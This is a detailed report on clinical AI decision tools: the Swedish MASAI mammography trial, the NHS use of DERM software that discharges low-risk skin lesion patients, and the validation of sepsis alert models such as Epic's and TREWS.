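The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The software failed for 342 women, and their scans got the usual two readers. The rule adjusts to how likely a woman is to have cancer, judged from her mammogram. It doesn't account for her history, so the same rule applied to women who had already had breast cancer.

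Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to two readers without AI. Radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 of every 1,000 in the other group. The number of false alarms was almost equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

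The number of cancers the radiologists missed can't be calculated from these figures, because a woman with a clear mammogram rarely has a biopsy. Researchers have to wait and count interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers on the mammogram. Others grew afterwards, and no way of reading the scan could have caught them. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these new cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers would suggest that one group's mammograms were read more accurately.

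Interval cancers also tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that their rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group (about 93).

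### What a 20% margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that researchers set before they see the results. They use this design when the new method's main advantage is something other than better outcomes, in this case fewer readings. The MASAI researchers chose a margin of 20%, so they would accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the usual one. They calculated that they would need 100,000 women.

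The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the procedure narrowly passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. For the 53,000 women in the AI group, this range means anywhere from about 33 fewer interval cancers than usual to about 17 more.

The confidence interval also includes 1 (no difference), so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41). News coverage often described the result as a 12% reduction. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) did so, but also quoted the researchers' statement that the trial was too small to show superiority.

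The 20% comes from a judgement, not a statistical formula. Like the threshold rule, it depends on how bad the errors are, in this case how many extra missed cancers would be acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time. The 20% is easier to defend in MASAI because the best estimate is that no extra cancers were missed.

### More cancers found, and which kinds

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The researchers calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and these 76 extra cancers account for about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity. The rest came from the AI group having about 11 fewer interval cancers.

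Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the difference. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and finding them earlier may help. The rest may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused any trouble and the women were treated unnecessarily. Sensitivity calculated this way counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. The next screening round will help distinguish these explanations, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if its extra cancers were simply found early.

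Hernström and colleagues address the worry about overdiagnosis by looking at the types of cancer found. Overdiagnosis is most often suspected with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. The AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the control group. But the lowest grade of in situ cancer in the ducts did not increase, and about half of the extra cases in the ducts were of the highest grade, which is likely to become invasive. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also interprets the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

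Small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. Screening found 100 grade I cancers, the least aggressive-looking invasive kind, in the AI group and 67 in the control group. That difference accounts for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. Other results suggest a benefit. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers, which have a poor outlook, in the AI group and 6 in the control group. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38, compared with 48). These numbers are small, and the trial has not yet followed the women long enough to measure deaths.

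### Several changes at once

The two groups differed in the number of readers, but radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores and marks and had an instruction about the highest-scoring scans. The trial tested this whole procedure, so its result does not establish that a single reader is enough for scores 1 to 9. Single reading could have missed some cancers while the marks helped radiologists find a larger number that they would otherwise have missed. Separating the two effects would require a third group of women, whose scans were all read by two radiologists with AI support.

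The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and look harder at high-risk ones. The scores could also lead to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer, if a radiologist hurries through a scan because it scored 2. In the highest-scoring 1%, at least, the radiologists often overruled the software, calling back only 38.9% of the women despite the instruction. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and a less experienced group might defer more.

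The radiologists may also have needed time to learn to work with the software and trust it, as Hernström and colleagues suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a 20% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. By the end of the trial, the increase was 29%. A programme that adopts the procedure may therefore see a smaller gain at first.

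### Other women, other versions, other programmes

All the women in MASAI lived in one part of Sweden, and one company made all the mammography machines. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. For extremely dense breasts, in which tumours are hard to see, Hall reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without. Nobody can compare sensitivity by ethnicity. The researchers explain that Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity, for privacy reasons, although up to 35% of the women invited come from immigrant backgrounds. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who took no part in the trial, lists the missing ethnicity data as a limitation, along with the use of a single AI system and the lack of long-term outcomes.

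Transpara has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Of the cancers found at screening, 93.5% scored 10 with the newer version and 87.1% with the older one, so the newer version would send more of them to two readers under MASAI's rule. Both versions also gave a 10 to about 45% of the earlier mammograms from women with interval cancers, on which screening had found nothing. AI could therefore draw attention to some cancers that radiologists overlook, but more than half of the interval cancers would still have had one reader.

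*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, compares MASAI with two other trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% CI 1.00 to 1.09). In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The reviewers pooled all three trials and obtained a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

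Routine programmes have also reported gains. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, with fewer false alarms and a third less reading for radiologists. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women were called back. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

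A Spanish trial went further than MASAI, because no radiologist read the low-risk scans. Some skin cancer software takes the same approach. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women and reduced workload by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15%, but the number of women called back rose by nearly as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* describes a much larger trial, funded by the British government, that will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites and test where AI fits best in the reading of mammograms.

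### Setting the cutoffs from a safety target

MASAI took its cutoff from Transpara's own scale. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the cutoff by working backwards from the reliability clinicians want, a method they call Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC).

Clinicians first set targets for the negative predictive value, the share of patients ruled out by the AI who are really healthy, and the positive predictive value, the share of patients ruled in who really have the disease. A computer then searches past cases with known outcomes for the highest cutoff at which the patients scoring below it meet the rule-out target, and the lowest cutoff at which the patients scoring above it meet the rule-in target. The AI may act alone in these two zones, and it defers to a doctor on scores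 in between, known as the grey zone. Stricter targets make the grey zone larger, so the AI decides fewer cases alone.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of them from women with cancer, using two commercial algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. One algorithm was better overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.928, compared with 0.882 for the other. But when they set both targets at 100%, so that the rule-out zone could contain no cancers, the better algorithm ruled out only 167 women, while the other ruled out 290.

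The area under the curve measures how often a woman with cancer scores higher than a woman without it, across all such pairs. One badly misjudged cancer hardly changes it. But the 100% rule-out zone has to stop at the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample, so an algorithm that gives one cancer a very low score can't rule out any of the healthy women who score above it, however well it ranks everyone else. With targets below 95%, which allow a few errors, the algorithm with the larger area left fewer cases for doctors.

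Kim and colleagues describe the algorithm with the larger area as operationally less safe. In this sample, though, the method did not allow either algorithm to rule out a woman with cancer, so the two differed in how much work they could take over without a miss. The result is also fragile because each cutoff depends on one mammogram, and the researchers acknowledge that cutoffs at such strict targets may be unstable. Even if none of 400 cancers falls below a cutoff, up to about 0.75% of cancers in similar new patients could do so, at the 95% confidence level.

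The targets also depend heavily on how common cancer is. Kim and colleagues give 99% as an example of a rule-out target for high-volume screening, which is demanding when 40% of the women have cancer. But in MASAI's AI group, only about 0.8% had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so software that ruled out every woman without looking at her scan would have been right about 99.2% of the time. A screening programme would need a far stricter target and far more than 1,000 scans to check it. Kim and colleagues simulated lower rates of cancer, down to 1%, but say that this doesn't replace testing in real clinics.

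The study also compared the algorithms with the radiologists who had originally read the scans. The radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where the AI rated cancer least likely. None of the women in the strictest zone had cancer, so the radiologists' only possible mistakes there were false alarms, and they had raised many. The AI could not be wrong in that zone because the researchers had set its limits using the women's known diagnoses. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI could counteract radiologists' tendency to see disease in healthy women.

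That may be true, but a sample with so many cancers is a poor guide to everyday screening. MASAI's radiologists raised false alarms for only about 1.5% of women. They could see which scans the AI had scored as low-risk, but this did not reduce false alarms. Showing the AI's assessment first also carries a risk, and Kim and colleagues suggest hiding it until the radiologist asks for it or has entered a provisional diagnosis.

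### What the guidelines recommend

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that programmes add AI support to double reading, but not replace double reading with a single radiologist supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional, and the experts behind them rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. According to the Commission, they decided on the recommendations in July 2023, before the first MASAI results came out.

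AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies have gone further and recommend using AI to choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore calls this a first in Europe. The guidelines, which are not binding, also repeat the European advice against replacing the second radiologist with AI. The two recommendations are compatible only if the European advice is about replacing that radiologist for every scan, because the scans that AI assigns to one reader lose their second radiologist.

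Radiology Business' *New guidelines recommend AI-based breast cancer risk assessments* describes 2026 advice from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, to use AI to estimate a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer from a routine mammogram. The network sets a threshold of 1.7% for considering further steps. The estimate is used to adjust her later care and doesn't affect how many radiologists read the mammogram she has just had.

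In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that 12 experts had started to review its recommendations on AI. MASAI's procedure falls between the two existing recommendations, because one radiologist with AI support read about 93% of scans and two radiologists read the rest.

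## Skin cancer referrals: software that discharges low-risk patients without a doctor

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) can now let software discharge low-risk patients with suspected skin cancer without any doctor looking at them, whereas at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. The London company Skin Analytics makes the software, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, already use it. All 18 trusts in south-east England are introducing it from autumn 2026, which adds another 9 million people to the population it covers.

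### From a photograph to a decision

A general practitioner who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, on which the NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. The software, DERM, analyses the picture and returns one label. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk used these labels in 2021 and 2022.

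| DERM's label | Target sensitivity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma | At least 95% | A dermatologist reviews the case urgently |
| Basal cell carcinoma | At least 90% | A dermatologist reviews the case urgently |
| Intraepidermal carcinoma or actinic keratosis (pre-cancers) | At least 90% | A dermatologist reviews the case urgently |
| Atypical mole | None given | A dermatologist reviews the case urgently |
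| Benign | None given | The patient can leave the urgent pathway |

DERM labels a lesion with the most dangerous diagnosis that reaches its threshold, even if another diagnosis is more likely. For example, if a lesion looks most like a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, but also reaches the threshold for melanoma, DERM labels it melanoma. The thresholds also take into account how harmful each cancer is. Skin Analytics accepts more missed basal cell carcinomas than missed melanomas because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, while melanoma causes about 90% of skin cancer deaths.

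*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a London hospital that ran the same version of DERM at two threshold settings on 789 lesions, 67 of them cancers. At the stricter setting, DERM labelled 182 lesions as cancer, of which 61 were. At the setting used in live clinics, it labelled 256 as cancer, of which 63 were. One of the extra cancers was a melanoma that DERM had labelled benign at the stricter setting.

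DERM isn't a learning system, because its algorithm stays fixed until the maker releases a new version. It also often defers to a dermatologist. Staff send a lesion straight to a dermatologist if it is wider than 15 millimetres, open, hidden by hair or a tattoo, or on a nail, palm or sole. About a quarter of the referrals in Birmingham and West Suffolk bypassed the software for these reasons or because of technical problems. DERM marked between 15% and 31% of all cases for discharge. This range is its coverage, because a dermatologist decides all the other cases.

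The software discharges patients only from the urgent pathway, so someone with another skin condition may still need a routine appointment. Patients receive the result with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes.

### Permission to act alone

DERM began as a Class I device that supported doctors' decisions. In 2022 it received a British Class IIa mark, which allowed it to make decisions on its own. Marsden and colleagues date this to April and Thomas and colleagues to June. On 6 February 2025, according to its *Regulatory Certification*, Skin Analytics announced a Class III mark under European law, the highest class for a medical device, for use without a clinician's review. In June 2026 it announced DERM Zero, a Class III version that works from an ordinary smartphone photograph without a dermoscope (Skin Analytics, 2026).

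Certification allows a company to sell a device, but NICE advises the NHS on whether to use it. NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), instead allows hospitals to use it for three years while the company gathers evidence. DERM may assess adults on the urgent pathway, within services where dermatologists work from photographs (teledermatology). A second read, in which a clinician checks the lesions DERM has cleared, is optional except for patients with black or brown skin, who must have one. Hospitals must also monitor the software's accuracy.

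NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent first. It suggests that a hospital new to DERM consider a second read until staff are confident using the software, then let it act alone.

Skin Analytics has to supply the evidence, and hospitals need not take part unless they agree to. The original plan, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), named three essential gaps:

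- DERM's accuracy compared with teledermatology alone
- its accuracy in people with black or brown skin
- its effect on the number of face-to-face appointments

To measure accuracy, NICE suggested comparing DERM and teledermatology with an expert panel's diagnoses, or following patients over time to find errors.

In March 2026 NICE revised the plan and moved the comparison with teledermatology from essential to supporting evidence. NICE now rates the evidence on this comparison as "good indirect evidence", having called it limited a year earlier. The essential gaps are now DERM's accuracy on the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and its effect on workload, costs and waiting times. NICE asks for data on DERM both acting alone and with a second read. It suggests comparing hospitals that use the software with others that don't, or the same hospital before and after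 adopting it.

The revised plan still lists diagnostic accuracy among the data to collect, but it no longer describes a study to find cancers in people whom DERM has cleared. This is a loss, because comparing the number of appointments before and after DERM's introduction can show whether it saves time, but not whether the patients it sent home had cancer.

### How many cancers DERM misses

In the London trial, at the live setting, DERM flagged 63 of 67 cancers (94.0%), and dermatologists who saw photographs caught 65 (97.0%). All four cancers that DERM missed were basal cell carcinomas. Its negative predictive value (how often an all-clear was right) was 99.2%, compared with 99.6% for the dermatologists. Two cancers account for that difference, and only eight of the 67 were melanomas. The comparison may also overstate the dermatologists' accuracy, because they discharged 35 lesions that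 DERM had labelled as cancer and nobody followed those patients up.

An earlier study compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person. NICE reports that DERM's sensitivity was 96.0% and the dermatologists' was 93.8%, but DERM cleared 45.0% of the lesions without cancer, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equally sensitive. The London trial set a non-inferiority margin for the share of lesions without cancer that DERM cleared, but not for sensitivity. NICE's committee concluded only that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive.

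Hospital data cover more patients. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the newer of two software versions flagged all 248 confirmed cancers, including 76 melanomas. Because there were only 76 melanomas, the true miss rate for melanoma could still be as high as 4%. The newer version also cleared far more benign lesions, but it flagged a smaller share of all lesions that needed referral, including pre-cancers and atypical moles. In Birmingham, that share fell from 93.4% to 87.4%.

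In their *Commentary* on these results, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that the recorded rate of skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% of cases in Birmingham between the two periods, and by more than a third in West Suffolk. They suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy, and concluded that the data did not support using AI alone. In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) answered that they had never counted waiting patients as benign, but agreed that more missed cancers might emerge. The delay matters because a dermatologist had referred some patients to the hospital after DERM cleared them, and any cancer found later in that group would be a miss by DERM.

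The newest figures come from the company's own staff. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, 77.5% of which had a confirmed outcome. Sensitivity was 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for squamous cell carcinoma and 97.9% for basal cell carcinoma. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma.

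As in breast screening, the rarity of the disease inflates these values. Only about 2% of the lesions with a confirmed outcome were melanomas, so clearing every lesion without examining it would have given a value of 98% for melanoma. The sensitivities are more informative, and imply that DERM cleared roughly 60 melanomas and 160 other skin cancers. Dermatologists gave every lesion in the study a second read, so they had a chance to catch these cancers.

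*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, pooled studies of how well dermatologists rule out melanoma. Stanciuc reports that dermatologists' negative predictive value was 98.9% in face-to-face checks, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease. But the two figures come from different patients, and independently assessed data are lacking, according to the white paper.

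### Patients whom nobody looks at again

A second read by a dermatologist is the main way to measure whether DERM can safely discharge patients on its own. Without it, the hospital learns nothing more about the patients DERM sends home. Dermatologists still examine the cases DERM flags and often order biopsies, so false alarms are soon found. Staff can therefore count how many flagged patients have cancer, but they can't calculate sensitivity, the share of all cancers that DERM flags.

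Even a second read is an imperfect check, because the reader usually sees only photographs and the patient's history, and doctors can't justify a biopsy for everyone who appears healthy. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that teledermatology catches 94.9% of skin cancers, so a reader may well miss a cancer that DERM also missed.

Hospitals could look for missed cancers among patients who come back. Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who returned to the same service with a cleared lesion that turned out to be cancer, and found none. But their data covered only 16 months, and a patient might go to another hospital or wait years to return.

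Having dermatologists recheck a random sample of the lesions DERM clears would give a faster warning. Suppose DERM clears 10,000 lesions and, as in the company's figures, 0.5% are cancers and 0.1% are melanomas. A dermatologist who checked one in ten would find about five cancers, including one melanoma. If the sample instead contained 15 cancers, the hospital would know that something had gone wrong, perhaps with a new camera or software version. But the sample would contain too few melanomas to show much about how often DERM misses them. Even at the company's rate, about 45 patients outside the sample would still be at home with an undetected cancer.

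The most complete check would be to match discharged patients with the national cancer registry after a year or two, much as the Swedish researchers counted interval cancers. The registry would also include cancers diagnosed elsewhere. Because some cancers develop after any examination, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients discharged by dermatologists. Specialists could then re-examine the original photographs to judge whether a cancer was already visible, as Skin Analytics does when it investigates a missed cancer. Registry data on basal cell carcinoma are less complete, so this method would work best for the more dangerous cancers.

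### Should the software act alone?

One argument for letting DERM act alone is that it could shorten waiting lists. According to NHS England, doctors referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 did not get an answer within 28 days. Only about 6% of those referred have skin cancer. One in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is in a patient on a slower, non-urgent list, according to a comment in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, and the delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. Dermatologists could see these patients sooner if they spent less time on harmless moles. The company expects DERM to free 13,500 consultant hours a year in the south-east.

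NICE is less sure that DERM will save this time. DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and does not diagnose other skin conditions, so some patients it discharges will join the routine queue. A good teledermatology service can also clear many patients. In the London trial, dermatologists cleared 71.9% of non-cancerous lesions and DERM cleared 73.3%, so DERM would mainly save the time dermatologists spend reading photographs.

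A second read reduces that saving. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, second readers overturned between 36% and 49% of DERM's discharges. Hospitals found 12 cancers among the 583 discharges overturned with the older version. By the time of the analysis, they had found none among the 734 overturned with the newer version.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that for every 10,000 urgent referrals, a second read takes up the equivalent of about 900 appointments and costs another £60,000. NICE's external reviewers estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 6% of patients have cancer and DERM can assess three-quarters of them, the second read would catch roughly 13 or 14 more cancers, using 65 to 70 appointments for each. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how many are melanomas rather than basal cell carcinomas. The estimate of 900 appointments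 comes from the company that would benefit from dropping the second read.

DERM has no label for rare skin cancers, and NICE's *Safety considerations* warns that software of this kind could miss them. Its tendency to choose the most dangerous label offers some protection. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM labelled 16 of 19 rare cancers as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma and the other three as benign. Two of those three were deposits of melanoma under normal-looking skin, which reviewers later judged unsuitable for the service, and one was a lymphoma. Nineteen cases are too few to establish how often DERM misses rare cancers, and the London trial included none.

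There is even less evidence for darker skin. Thomas and colleagues had confirmed diagnoses for 94 lesions in the two darkest skin types, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM flagged it, and cleared 44% of the benign lesions. The company's more recent data also contain no missed cancers in these patients, but NICE considers the numbers too small. Patients with darker skin have a lower prior probability of cancer, since white people are 20 to 30 times more likely to get the high-risk skin cancers, yet they get more human review. The extra review makes sense because nobody knows how often DERM would miss their cancers, which doctors tend to find late.

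Skin Analytics replies that healthcare professionals are also less accurate on darker skin, and that the extra check affects only about 2% to 4% of patients, so it makes little difference to DERM's overall performance. But the check depends on staff recording skin type, and in Birmingham they left it blank for 63% of lesions in the first period and 35% in the second. DERM doesn't assess palms, soles or nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma, so its results can't show how well the whole service protects these patients.

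Liability is less settled than accuracy. If a dermatologist wrongly discharges a patient, a named professional made the decision. If DERM does so alone, responsibility could fall on the manufacturer, on the trust that chose to drop the second read, or on the person who decided that the lesion was suitable for the software. Thomas and colleagues mention liability as a consideration but do not propose who should bear it. NICE's guidance leaves clinicians responsible for making decisions that suit the individual patient, which is hard to apply when no clinician has made the decision. A patient's informed consent to assessment by software does not determine who is liable for its mistakes.

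## Sepsis alerts: a risk score that failed outside its maker's tests, and one that helped

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the immune response damages the patient's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital had sepsis, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Antibiotics and fluids save more lives when clinicians start them early, but the first signs vary and resemble those of other illnesses. Sepsis also tends to develop soon after a patient arrives, so a warning that comes a few hours late may be useless.

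A sepsis alert system keeps recalculating a patient's risk from the hospital's electronic record, whereas skin cancer software assesses a lesion once. The best-known system comes from Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals. The original Epic Sepsis Model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. The score reflected how likely sepsis was but not how much a missed case would harm the patient, and the same threshold applied to everyone.

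### Epic's first model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model alerted staff to nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis. It still missed two-thirds of the cases, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

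Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases.

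The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

### How a doctor's orders leak into the score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as a predictor, so it raises the patient's score at 2:20. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5:00. A study that counts every prediction made before 5:00 will treat the higher score as a useful early warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage.

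Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and limited which predictions they counted in two successive steps.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
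| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than a patient picked at random.

Leakage explains only part of the fall, because early predictions also use less information. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's.

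The strictest count may be a little unfair to Epic, because the first order was often a blood test for lactate, which a doctor might request as a precaution, and a later alert could still speed up treatment. But when the researchers counted every prediction up to the first antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was still only 0.55. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

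Even a model without leakage can be trained to predict the wrong moment. Many developers train on Sepsis-3, a standard definition that requires organ damage and a suspected infection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. Their average choice was seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before the patient meets the definition would still come three hours after the clinicians' average start time.

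### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the original's weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each tuned it. For each system, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

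| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, a test the original had failed, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

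The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't use another's. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would miss far more than 40% of its cases. Michigan's 60% detection rate also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the threshold of 14 caught about 42% of all cases.

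False alarms remain the main weakness, and the usual way of counting them understates the problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined this way of counting in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The new model was running there, but clinicians never saw its scores, and the hospitals had not tuned it. Researchers usually give each patient one score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. By this method, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one.

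The researchers then tested, hour by hour, how well the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, so the system is muted when the true alert is due.

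The single threshold also worked very differently by age. The model flagged 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, compared with 35% among those under 34. It also flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Older patients whom it never flagged had a 3.5% chance of sepsis, compared with 0.5% for younger ones. A lower threshold for older patients would find some of these missed cases, but it would also add false alarms in the group that already has the most.

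Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that 60% of alerts should be correct, and every alert system in this section falls far short of that. The target seems too strict for sepsis, because a bedside check takes minutes and a missed case can be fatal. But each false alarm does more harm as their number grows, because staff start to ignore alerts.

### TREWS, and what a prompt response is worth

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also monitors records and flags high-risk patients. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how Roy Adams and colleagues followed its use in five hospitals over two years. Most earlier favourable studies of sepsis AI had only analysed old records. Healthcare Dive reports that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if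 a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* puts the reduction at 18%, in a study of more than 764,000 encounters.

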